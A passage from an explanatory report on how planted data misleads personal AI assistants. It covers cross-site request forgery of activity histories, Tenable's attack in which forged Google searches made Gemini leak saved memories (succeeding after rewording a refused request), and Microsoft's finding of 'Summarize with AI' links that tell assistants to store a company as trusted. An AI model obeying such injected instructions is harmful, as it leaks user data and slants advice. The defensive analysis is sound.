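# Personal AI assistants that learn user habits: how planted data misleads them and what limits the risk

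## How an assistant learns about its user, and how false data gets in

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers questions and does tasks for one user, and keeps information about her between conversations. Most current assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Everything an assistant holds about a user is her user profile, which consists of the facts she told it, the log of her searches and purchases, and whatever the assistant infers from these. The profile saves her from repeating herself, but it also gives other people a way to influence her assistant, because a good part of the material behind it comes from web pages, documents and messages that she did not write. Planted data is false or promotional information that someone other than the user puts where the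 assistant will learn from it.

Ruth, an imaginary user, is vegetarian, orders groceries from the same supermarket every Friday and swims on Tuesday evenings. She told her assistant about her diet, and it worked out the supermarket from her orders and the swimming from her calendar. When she asks for a shopping list, it proposes meatless dinners from that supermarket's range, with a quick meal for Tuesday. If her profile also contained a preference for brand X, an oat drink she has never bought, the list would include it but still look sensible, and Ruth would have no particular reason to ask why it was there.

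### Three sources of a user profile

A saved memory is a fact, preference or instruction that the assistant stores as text and reuses in later conversations. Some are saved at the user's explicit request, but ChatGPT can also save details that it judges useful, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include a fact about the user, "Remember that I don't own a car", and an instruction to the assistant, "Always give me vegetarian recipes", both of which Gemini keeps in the same place.

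Activity history is the log of a person's searches, views, clicks and purchases, from which an assistant infers preferences the person hasn't stated. If a user turns on Personal Intelligence, which Google says personalises answers using her other Google services, Gemini can draw on her YouTube history and on saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Inferences from activity history are unreliable even when nobody interferes. If she looks up a lamb recipe for her sister, the log records the search but not the reason for it, so the assistant may infer that she likes lamb herself.

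The third source is the mail, calendar, files and photos in connected accounts that the user allows the assistant to read. In Gemini these include Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Google Photos. Outsiders can add data to some of these accounts directly. For example, anyone who knows Ruth's email address can send a message to her inbox.

Past conversations also contribute to the profile, but they don't fit neatly under any one of these headings. A chat can lead to a saved memory, but both products also consult the chats themselves. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls what Gemini derives from these chats "personalised insights".

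### How ChatGPT and Gemini keep and show memory

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list that ChatGPT added to during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a coming trip. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process, also called dreaming, that from April 2025 went through past conversations and built a picture of the user without being asked. The 2026 version of the memory system is based on that process. So ChatGPT could have learned Ruth's diet from a few conversations about meatless dinners, even if she never asked it to remember.

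A ChatGPT user can read a summary of the assistant's memory and correct it, though OpenAI cautions that the summary is high-level and may omit details. ChatGPT may also show "Sources" under a personalised answer, such as a past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. These may not include every factor either.

Google introduced a similar page, also called Memory summary, in November 2026. Its categories include relationships, work, travel and lifestyle, and users can check when Gemini added or changed an item, according to the news agency report *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (WAM, 2026). The page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the United States.

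*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a small trial of such a page. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the summary listed the cats in English. The page thus shows the system's version of what the user said, and may not preserve her original words. She then typed a request to remove the cats. Gemini could no longer say how many she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats.

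The same fact is often stored in several places. If a user deletes a chat that mentions their diet, a saved memory made from it can remain. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini may otherwise retrieve it from a remaining copy. A planted item can also survive in another copy, so memory settings mainly help users who know what to look for.

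### Write, retrieve, use

Information passes through three steps on its way from a web page to a recommendation. In the write step it enters memory. In the retrieve step the system brings it back in a later conversation. In the use step it affects an answer or an action. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this into two formulas. The first covers the session in which the assistant stores something:

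*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

Here *M* is the memory before the session and *M*′ the memory after it. *U* is the input, which consists of the user's question together with any page or document that comes with it, and *W* is whatever decides what to store. The second formula covers a later session with a new input *U*′:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

*R* selects the stored items that seem relevant to the new input, and *G*, the language model, produces the answer *y* from the input and those items. The weak point is in the first formula, where Ruth's question and a stranger's web page reach *W* as parts of a single input. *W* has to distinguish which parts are about Ruth and determine whether they are true.

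An attack has to get through all three steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planted sentence enters memory in 90% of attempts, that the system retrieves it in half of the relevant later conversations, and that it changes the answer in 80% of those. The full attack then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of attempts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves his aim, so in this example it is 90% if the aim is to get the sentence into memory and 36% if the aim is to change an answer. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which step the researchers measured, which is why Pulipaka and colleagues report the steps separately.

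In some systems the language model writes to memory itself. While answering Ruth, it can call a memory tool, a function that stores a line of text. In others a separate program, the memory manager, reads the conversation and selects what to store. Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an assistant, works this way. In the first design, an attacker must get the model to call the tool. In the second, the manager may store a planted sentence even if the model's reply to Ruth doesn't use it, provided the manager's input includes the page. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the manager often runs after the conversation, when the system has already taken in the hostile text, so a defence that checks the conversation as it happens acts too early to stop the write. OpenAI's dreaming, like the second design, works in the background, though the company does not describe it as a separate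 product.

What sets off a write also varies. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels in AI agents:

- A text directly orders the agent to store something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The provider's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the agent judges each text against that rule.
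- The agent condenses a long conversation into a summary, and the summary goes into memory.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

A direct order dictates what is stored. In the other three channels, the model infers what is worth keeping, and an attacker can influence that judgment without giving an order. For instance, when a model summarizes a conversation, it tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears in several texts is more likely to be kept. A reusable procedure can also preserve an unwanted step. If Ruth's agent once picked up an extra step from a recipe site while placing her Friday grocery order, that step can become part of every Friday order.

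An assistant normally retrieves only part of what it has stored. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response. Many memory systems search by similarity of meaning. They turn each stored sentence and the new question into lists of numbers, then select the sentences whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted preference for brand X can therefore go unused for weeks while Ruth asks about swimming, then be retrieved when she asks what to put in her coffee. An attacker can exploit this by wording the planted item to resemble questions he expects.

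**Using.** A retrieved item can have an effect before the assistant starts writing its answer. ChatGPT may put remembered details, such as a dietary preference, into its search query for a restaurant. The profile then limits which restaurants ChatGPT considers, and Ruth never sees the others. *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that shopped from a large catalogue. The agent consulted its memory briefly in the first few turns and then searched at length for products. When it started from a wrong preference, its later searches went in the wrong direction and it seldom recovered. The agent made these mistakes without being attacked, but a planted preference would enter at the same early point.

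A personal agent is an assistant that can also act for its user, for example by sending mail, changing files or buying goods, so its mistakes can do more harm. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as unexpected purchases.

### False facts and hidden instructions

Two further terms, which overlap, describe how planted data misleads an assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the assistant obeys instructions in a page, file or message that it was only meant to read. Memory poisoning means planting data in saved memory so that it affects later, unrelated conversations. Microsoft researchers defined it similarly in February 2026 and noted that the assistant afterwards treats the outsider's instructions or "facts" as the user's own preferences. If a page makes Ruth's assistant praise brand X once, in its summary of that page, that is injection without poisoning. It would be both if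 the page made the assistant store a line about brand X for next month. A false order confirmation in her inbox is planted data even if nothing from it reaches her saved memories.

The planted content can be a hidden instruction, such as "always recommend brand X", or a false fact, such as "she prefers brand X". A common defence is to search incoming text for commands. Microsoft, for example, advises security teams to look for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Hidden instructions often contain such wording, and Dash and colleagues call them strong-signal attacks. In weak-signal attacks, by contrast, the text reads like ordinary information and contains no command. The agent stores it because its job is to store information that looks relevant.

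Planted facts and planted instructions are harder to separate than the two examples suggest. Dash and colleagues count the phrase "the user prefers" as a detectable marker when it appears on a web page, since web pages do not normally discuss their readers' preferences. In the experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues, the stored item could be a plain fact even though it came from text instructing the assistant to store it. A filter that checks incoming text has some chance of catching that instruction. A filter that checks memory has only the stored fact to examine, such as a preference for a certain drink, because the instruction is not saved with it.

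Stricter filters can block preferences the user really holds. Ruth may well have written "always give me vegetarian recipes", so a rule against "always" would delete something she meant. The assistant also cannot reject whatever contradicts the profile, because of preference drift, a real change in what the user wants. If Ruth starts eating fish, the assistant ought to notice. To judge the line about brand X, it would need provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and through which channel. Dash and colleagues, who tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, find no robust way of tracking provenance in current systems. ChatGPT's list of sources and the dates in Gemini's summary help somewhat, but they leave the checking to the user, and a date alone does not show whether an item came from her or from a web page.

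A false fact can influence an assistant as much as an instruction can. OpenAI judges an assistant's memory partly by whether it follows the user's preferences, so an assistant that works as OpenAI intends will also act on a false preference.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A false entry planted in one user's profile changes only that user's answers, so someone else can ask their own assistant the same question and still get a sound reply. By contrast, manipulating a search engine's ranking, or the text from which a model learns, changes results for everybody, and other people can notice. An attacker who targets profiles doesn't have to single out one person, though, because a single web page can plant the same false entry in the profile of every visitor whose assistant reads it.

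Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. assume nearly the same attacker. He controls something the assistant will read during normal use, such as a web page, a shared document, an email or the output of an online tool. He cannot directly read or write to the memory store, or change the model or the provider's instructions, and he takes no part in the later conversation where the planted item takes effect. He has to guess what Ruth's profile contains, and a claim about a popular kind of product is a good guess because it suits many people.

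Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot send messages in the user's name. Microsoft describes links that weaken this assumption. They open an assistant with a request already typed in, so one click by Ruth submits a stranger's words as if they were hers. An assistant that trusts every message from its user would accept the request, even if it distrusts every web page.

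## Forged browsing and search histories: YouTube, Google and Amazon in 2013, Gemini in 2025

Once Ruth opens a web page, it can make her browser send requests in her name without another click. Her browser fetches the pictures and other parts that the page calls for, and some of these may be on another company's servers. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) used this behaviour to add false entries to people's activity histories. Their page made a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon. The service logged each request as something the visitor had watched, searched for or looked at, and changed its recommendations to match.

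The study long predates today's assistants, but Gemini can now draw on the same YouTube and Search histories. In 2025 the security company Tenable showed that forged searches could make Gemini leak personal data.

### How a stranger's page acts in the user's name

The technique is called cross-site request forgery. When Ruth logs in to a website, it gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her. The browser sends the cookie with each later request to that website, even if a page on another website triggered the request. The cookie shows that the request came from Ruth's browser, but not whether she meant to send it.

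*CORSICA* (2020) describes a 2007 attack on Gmail in which a hostile page made the visitor's browser ask Gmail for a filter that forwarded all her mail to the attacker. Websites commonly defend against this kind of attack, called request forgery, with a token, which is a secret value tied to the user's session. The website refuses any request that lacks the token, and a stranger's page doesn't know its value. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) still counts request forgery among the primary attacks that one website can launch against another.

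Xing and colleagues forged requests that looked trivial compared with a change to a mail filter, such as a search or a video view. The services had a reason to accept these requests from other sites. Google, for example, recorded searches that people typed on other companies' pages because this gave it more data for personalisation. It would have lost that data if it had required a token with every search. They conclude that only the services, not browser makers, could stop the attack.

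The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker models the personalisation. He works out how the service turns a history into recommendations, either from published papers or by experimenting.
2. He chooses the seed, which is the activity he will forge. It often differs from the thing he wants to promote. YouTube did not recommend videos that a user had already watched, so a forged view of the promoted video itself would have kept it out of her recommendations. He needed a different video that tended to lead to it.
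3. He injects the seed through a page that the victim visits, in most cases while she is logged in to the service.

The attack adds forged entries to a user's history, but the study's success rates measure how often the promoted item then appeared in front of the user. Xing and colleagues did not measure whether anyone clicked on it or bought it.

### Results on YouTube, Google and Amazon

YouTube tracked how likely people were to watch and enjoy one video after watching a large part of another. The attacker looked for seed videos linked in this way to his own, and if there were none, he could create the link. The researchers did this by uploading two three-minute videos and asking volunteers to watch one after the other. Fewer than 70 views of each were enough. Of the 20 to 40 suggestions beside a video, two depended on the user's own history, and the attacker targeted those two.

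The attack worked every time on new accounts. The researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers, forged views to promote one channel at a time, and then opened 114 videos. Beside each video, both personalized slots showed videos from the promoted channel. A new video that the researchers had uploaded themselves also appeared on the attacked accounts, but not on new accounts they had left alone.

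The researchers then tried to promote one moderately popular channel to 22 volunteers who had long viewing histories. Each volunteer watched three videos of their choice. For 14 of the 22 (64%), at least one promoted video appeared beside all three.

A forged view consisted of two requests, one reporting that the video had started and the other that the user had watched it for a long time. YouTube could have ignored the second request when it came too soon for the length of the video. The researchers suggest this defence but doubt it would work, since an attacker can wait before sending the second request or choose a very short video. In their tests, a single two-second video led YouTube to recommend several long ones.

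Google's personalisation was harder to model because the company did not publish the details. Earlier research pointed to two kinds. Short-term personalisation used the last few searches, so someone who looked for "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" would see more results for inexpensive maternity clothes. Long-term personalisation used the whole search history, so a search for "Egypt" could bring up tourism for one person and the Arab Spring for another.

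The short-term attack needed one to three forged searches, whose words fitted the promoted website but none of its close rivals. For the long-term attack, the researchers allowed 25 forged searches, which a page could send in about half a minute before Google identified them as automated. They ran both attacks on accounts with no search history.

| Attack on Google | Websites already on the first page that rose | Websites on the second or third page that reached the first | How long the effect lasted |
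|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 371 of 846 (44%) | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | Ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first |
| Long-term | 851 of 4,959 (17%) | 80 of 11,020 (0.7%) | 72% of a sample of 100 still promoted after 60 further searches |

For websites on the first page, any rise counted as a success, and most websites in the short-term test gained only one or two places. Websites in tenth place moved up in 62.8% of the short-term attempts, while those in second place reached the top in only 1.1%. The short-term attack also required the victim to search for the right thing within minutes of visiting the attacker's page.

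The long-term figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. The researchers tried 25 random sets of keywords for each website and counted a success if any one set kept the website higher in the results through 20 unrelated searches. An attacker could test sets the same way on his own account, but one who used the first set he thought of would have a success rate below 17%.

Amazon's homepage recommended products based on what a shopper had recently viewed and on her latest search. Her browser stored this information in cookies, so the attack worked even if she wasn't logged in. The researchers tried to promote the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories, and on average about 78% appeared on the victim's homepage. The rate was only 5% for gift cards, partly because searches for them always brought up Amazon's own cards. It was 25% for films and television, where Amazon often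 recommended the first or latest episode of a series instead of the one the researchers had chosen, and they counted only exact matches.

Obscure products did worse because Amazon had few purchases linking them to other products. Among 3,000 products chosen at random, those in the top 2,000 of their category had at least a 50% chance of being recommended when the authors forged product views. So the attack could help brand X if it already sold reasonably well, but would do little for a drink that hardly anyone bought.

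### Why a long history often helped

The attack was less effective on the volunteers' YouTube accounts than on the new ones. To find out why, the researchers examined the histories of ten volunteers who gave permission, which ranged from a few hundred videos to tens of thousands. Promoted videos tended to appear less often on accounts with longer histories, but the trend was rough. One account with almost 3,500 earlier views showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

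The likely reason is that promoted videos had to compete with suggestions based on the user's real history for the same two places. YouTube seemed to favour longer videos and, less strongly, videos with more views. On the resistant accounts, most of the genuine suggestions were longer and more popular than the promoted videos. Despite a long history, the user with 3,500 views mostly received genuine suggestions that were shorter than the promoted videos, so they were weaker competition even though they generally had more views.

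Long histories gave users less protection on Google. The researchers took the attacks that had succeeded on empty accounts and repeated them on the accounts of ten volunteers with extensive search histories. On average, 97.1% of the short-term attacks and 77.78% of the long-term ones still worked. As a share of all the websites the researchers had tried to promote, that would be roughly 33% and 4.5%. Older searches could hardly interfere with the short-term attack, which relied on the last few searches. In the long-term attack, the researchers suspect that forged keywords counted for less when the user had already searched for related things. On Amazon, only the latest activity mattered, so a long history should give no protection.

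In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (2019), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues altered unencrypted web pages as they passed through a router, so that the pages secretly opened YouTube videos in the visitor's browser. They used nine test accounts and emptied the watch histories of five. YouTube's homepage recommended far more of the promoted videos to those five than to the four with intact histories, and the researchers conclude that new users are more vulnerable. Nine accounts is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the perfect score on new accounts in 2013.

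The same method failed on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. None of the 50 products that the attacker tried to promote appeared in 100 checks of one user's homepage, mainly because her history had little effect on the products listed there. Taobao filled that list with products it wanted to promote.

Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks on single users with attacks on all users. When they opened pairs of YouTube videos together anonymously for a week, YouTube began to recommend one video beside the other to all users in 7 of 100 cases. When logged-in accounts opened the pairs, the recommendation appeared for those accounts in about 68% of cases. Misleading individual users is therefore much easier than misleading everyone.

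This suggests that the risk is greatest while a user's history is short, either because she is new to the assistant or because she has just deleted her history, although deletion also removes any forged entries. The amount of history on a given subject may matter more than the total. Ruth has years of grocery orders, but if she has never looked up an oat drink, the assistant has no genuine searches to weigh against a few forged ones for brand X.

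### Forged interests for advertisers

*Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) showed that forged activity could earn money through advertising, which Xing and colleagues had not shown in their earlier work. A website owner forges visits by his readers to other sites, such as health or business sites, and advertisers then pay him more to reach those readers. The researchers replayed the browsing of 619 real users and recorded the advertisements that Google's DoubleClick exchange delivered. Forging a visit to a particular advertiser's site, which led that advertiser to target the user as a potential customer, influenced up to 74% of the advertisements. Forging general interests influenced up to 12%. The researchers estimated that the two methods together raised website owners' revenue by about a third on average. The advertisements changed almost immediately, even though each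 replayed user already had a browsing history.

### Forged searches that Gemini obeyed

Tenable found the weakness in a Gemini feature that used people's Google searches to personalise answers. The company published a security advisory, *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, in July 2025 and a fuller account, *The Trifecta*, that September.

As in 2013, the attack began with a page that made the visitor's browser run Google searches, which Google then logged as the visitor's own. Planting searches had become a little harder, because those run from a hidden part of the page, which had worked for Xing and colleagues, no longer seemed to enter the history. The page instead had to briefly redirect the browser itself to Google.

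The forged searches were sentences instructing Gemini what to do when the user next greeted it. When she later opened Gemini, it read them along with her real searches and followed them. It answered her greeting with a link whose URL contained personal information Gemini held about her, such as her saved memories and location. If she clicked the link, the attacker's server received the data. This is indirect prompt injection but not memory poisoning, because the instructions were in her activity history, not her saved memories. They could still affect a conversation unrelated to the page.

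Tenable also found a way to extract data without the user clicking anything. Injected instructions could make Gemini use its tool for opening web pages to request an address on the attacker's server, with the user's saved information included in the address. Gemini rejected a plainly worded attempt as suspicious, but Tenable succeeded after rewording it.

Gemini did not process forged searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so Tenable split its instructions across several searches. A few forged searches could also go unread in an active user's large history, so Tenable added a great many to make the attack more reliable. The victim had to visit the page and then use Gemini with search personalisation. Tenable rated the risk as "Medium". It showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate, so the result cannot be compared with the 2013 percentages.

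Tenable reported the problem to Google on 4 April 2025. Google classified it as an "Abuse Risk" and awarded a bounty within a week. The repair took longer, and Tenable postponed its advisory to 25 July at Google's request. Google rolled back the vulnerable model, continued to strengthen its defences against injected instructions, and stopped the browsing tool from sending data out in such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Google fixed these flaws and a third one, in a Gemini tool that summarises cloud service logs. An outsider could write an instruction into a log entry, and Gemini would follow it.

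These fixes affect what Gemini does after it reads a hostile search. Tenable mentions no change that would keep forged searches out of the history.

### What changed when a language model read the log

In 2013 a forged search could only count as a sign of interest, which might move a website up a few places. A language model reads the same entry as text, which can contain a request. An attacker could therefore try to steal information as well as promote a website, using a false entry in one part of the profile to expose information from another, such as the saved memories.

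A long history helped protect users against the older attack because their genuine activity outweighed the forged activity. A forged instruction can take effect as soon as the model reads it, however much genuine activity surrounds it. A long history can still make the model less likely to read the forged entry, which is presumably why Tenable had to add so many.

The older attack may also work on an assistant. A forged search for "brand X oat drink" contains no instruction, but the assistant might conclude from it that Ruth likes the brand. Tenable did not test this case.

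Other researchers have done little on it either. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) distinguishes profile pollution, in which an attacker alters a real user's history, from data poisoning, in which the attacker invents users to distort the data a recommender learns from. Much of the recent work on recommenders built on language models is closer to data poisoning. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses a few fake accounts. In *VirusCascade* (2026), the attacker controls several users and gives them believable histories that lead step by step to the promoted item. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrupts the memories of recommender agents through planted text. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) alters the histories of existing users, but it targets a conventional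 recommender.

The closest experiment is *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024). It targets a language model that makes recommendations from a written prompt listing the items a user has interacted with. The attacker uses a second language model to test which extra items or words do the most damage and where to insert them. *CheatAgent* reports that the attack was effective on three datasets, but it was designed to make recommendations worse in general, not to promote a chosen product. It also assumes that the attacker can already change the prompt, so it doesn't address how to plant the data, which Xing and colleagues had done with request forgery.

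Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, propose a defence that runs when the recommender reads the history. It checks which items other shoppers tend to choose together and removes or replaces those that don't fit, such as a tie between a skirt and a pair of heels. Because the defence relies on attackers adding irrelevant items, it might miss an oat drink planted among Ruth's vegetarian groceries and wrongly flag her first real order of fish.

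An attacker may not need to forge anything if an agent produces the activity itself. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies a language-model agent that has a person's profile and reacts to posts on social media. The attacker knows the profile and publishes a set of posts tailored to it just once. When the agent likes one of these posts, the platform shows the agent more of them, and eventually even posts that match the profile poorly take up much of its feed. A token would not help, because the agent really did like the post.

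## "Summarize with AI" buttons that ask the assistant to favour a company

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies also use these buttons to ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The forged searches and video views of 2013 entered a user's activity history without any action on her part, whereas these buttons require her to click. The assistant then receives the request as her own message, and the request is meant to change her saved memories.

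### How a prefilled link works

The button is a prefilled link, a web address that contains the text of the request. Microsoft says most major assistants accept such links, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Clicking the button runs the request immediately in the user's logged-in account.

Suppose Ruth is reading a long article about plant milks on a recipe site owned by the maker of brand X, and she clicks the "Summarize with AI" button. Her assistant summarises the article, but the link also contains an instruction to remember the site as an authority on vegetarian food. If the assistant complies, it adds this to her saved memories. When she asks weeks later what to put in her coffee, the assistant consults that site because it is saved as an authority.

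This direct order to store something is the simplest of the four channels that Dash and colleagues distinguish. Microsoft classes it as prompt injection, but it isn't indirect injection, because the order arrives where the user's own words normally go. Even a memory system that recorded the source of each entry would list Ruth, unless it also recorded that the message was filled in by a link.

Microsoft demonstrated the technique with a made-up productivity website. After the click, the request appeared in the assistant's input field, and the saved memories then listed the website as a trusted source. So at least one assistant, which Microsoft doesn't name, stored the entry at least once.

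### How Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies

The researchers found these buttons while looking for Reprompt, an attack in which a prefilled link sends the assistant to a hostile website that completes the attack. Noam Kochavi, one of the researchers, describes the search in *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a 2026 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. They searched emails and messages for links that opened an assistant with a prefilled request containing another web address. Many of the results were innocent, since prefilled links are an intended feature, but the word "remember" stood out. The first link with that word led to the website of an education service, which had buttons for all the major assistants. The researchers then extended the search from Copilot to other assistants.

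They found 50 distinct prompts in links seen in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. Giorgio Severi, who studies attacks on AI memory at Microsoft, said on the podcast that he had expected it to take much longer for anyone to use such a technique for money.

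Most of Microsoft's published examples ask the assistant to treat a website as a trusted or authoritative source on some subject. The most aggressive ones put whole advertisements into memory, including product features and selling points. A "trusted source" entry could affect answers to every question on the subject, not just those about one product. Many of the websites also have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts the website may also trust what people unconnected to the company post there.

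The 50 prompts are a poor guide to how common the practice is. The search could easily have missed a button on a website that nobody linked to by email. Microsoft notes that every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "as a trusted source", but the researchers had selected links by such words, so the sample can't show how many companies phrase the request differently. Microsoft also doesn't report the number of clicks, and outsiders can't check the cases because the researchers removed the companies' names.

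Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, which it thinks explain the rapid spread. One is CiteMET, a free code package that adds the buttons to a website. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds "Summarize with AI" Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) names a second, AI Share Button URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. Website plugins also let companies adopt the technique without writing code.

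### What nobody has measured

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many of the 50 prompts led to a stored memory, how many recommendations changed, or whether anyone was harmed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. It therefore gives no attack success rate for the write, retrieve or use step from the first section.

In an example that Microsoft calls hypothetical, a chief financial officer asks his assistant to compare suppliers of cloud computing, and it strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictitious company. His firm commits millions to a contract. He has forgotten that weeks earlier he clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, which planted the recommendation. Microsoft then adds that "this isn't a thought experiment", but it had observed only attempts to plant recommendations and describes no purchase that resulted from one. Its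 other scenarios, such as a small business that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency, are also illustrations.

Some later accounts overstate the findings. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a database of AI incidents, reports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies". Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) says the technique "worked against" Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and others, although Microsoft had only listed the assistants that such links can open.

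The sellers' evidence is no better. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025), by the marketer who invented the CiteMET method, presents screenshots of his traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as results. He put the buttons on his 20 most visited pages first and reports that it "went well", but he describes no comparison with similar pages without buttons. Visits from ChatGPT also don't show that its memory played any part, because a reader who has just asked for a summary may follow a link back to the article.

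LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, from the company that maintains the CiteMET package, argues that the buttons work because ChatGPT stores facts only when the user requests or confirms them. A much larger dataset contradicts this account of ChatGPT's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT memories and attributed only 4.64% to direct commands from users, while ChatGPT had made the rest automatically. This suggests that a link might add to ChatGPT's memory even without a command to remember something, if ChatGPT infers an interest from the summary the user seems to have asked for. The figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT obeys such commands, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the buttons work.

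Research published after Microsoft's report has not filled the gap. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collects real instructions that website owners had placed in their pages for AI systems. Some have the same promotional aim. One website owner asked for a positive review of an Excel tutorial, and another declared their page the authoritative source on its subject and told the AI to trust no other. However, these instructions are in the text of the page, not in prefilled links.

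In November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro, in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. His account seems hard to reconcile with the figure of 31 companies in 60 days, unless businesses that promote themselves don't count as attackers.

### Search optimisation or adware

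The sellers present the buttons as a new form of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting web pages to appear higher in search results. Yesilyurt calls his method "SEO for AI memory" and recommends it to website owners who are losing visitors from Google. Berry (2025) defends the buttons in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, arguing that readers choose to click and get something useful in return, whereas an ordinary share button only sends the article to other people.

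Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a computer and keeps showing advertisements. Its reasons are that the planted entry stays on the user's side, gets there without her clear awareness or informed consent, and is meant to promote the same brand repeatedly.

Berry is right about the summary, since Ruth wanted one and received it. But the label doesn't mention her saved memories, so her click can't count as agreement to change them. Yesilyurt and Berry both compare the method to building an email list, but people who join a mailing list know they have joined. Yesilyurt himself writes that the buttons "nudge" users to "inject your content into prompts".

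A careful user could discover the second request. If she points her mouse at the button, her browser shows the address, but it is long and has codes in place of spaces. The request also appears in the assistant's input field, but the assistant may already be carrying it out by the time she can read it. On a phone she has no mouse pointer, and Berry tells marketers that most AI use happens on phones.

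After Microsoft's report, the prompt engineer behind CiteMET told de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, that "remember" was never meant to be coercive. But Microsoft's complaint is about what users know, and they can be unaware of even a polite instruction. Berry warns his readers against "manipulative prompts", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, because he says AI platforms detect and ignore them. The template he recommends still asks the assistant to remember the brand as an expert.

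A "trusted source" entry also differs from SEO because it changes the assistant's record of what one user trusts, rather than the company's own pages. People still see an optimised page next to those of its rivals, but this user may see only the resulting recommendation. Yesilyurt suggests that shops run a button campaign before Black Friday, so that their brand is already in customers' AI memory when they start asking what to buy. The customers would have no reason to connect the assistant's advice with a summary they requested weeks earlier.

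Microsoft's comparison with adware is sound on consent but weaker on effect. Adware reliably puts advertisements on the screen, while a planted memory may never affect an answer. A user who finds the entry can also delete it in her settings. However, she can see from pop-up advertisements that something is wrong with her computer, whereas a slanted recommendation looks like any other answer.

Prefilled links are not objectionable in themselves. Several of Yesilyurt's examples offer to compare a product with its alternatives or adapt a recipe to a dietary restriction, without any request about memory, and Ruth might well find these useful. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, published by Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, proposes to separate marketing from poisoning by whether the prompt tries to change the assistant's memory. Under this standard, a payment company's prefilled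 question about how well its own service works is aggressive marketing, while an instruction to save the company as a trusted source is poisoning.

After Microsoft's report, Reflectiz found two more examples on live websites. A company that sells consent-management software had put summary buttons on its blog, and the links also included an instruction to tag the article as a source of expertise. On pages comparing itself with competitors, a web security company invited visitors to ask AI instead of taking its word for it. The link included instructions to base the summary only on the company's own page and to save the company as a trusted source.

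The second example shows a weakness in where Reflectiz draws the line. The invitation offered an outside opinion, but the request ruled one out, so the visitor would have been misled even if the assistant had stored nothing. Whether a button does what its label leads users to expect is therefore a better test than memory alone. A button labelled "Summarize this page and save us as a trusted source" would pass, although presumably few people would click it. The companies' legal liability is a separate question that depends on the laws covered in later sections.

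### Advice to users and Microsoft's safeguards

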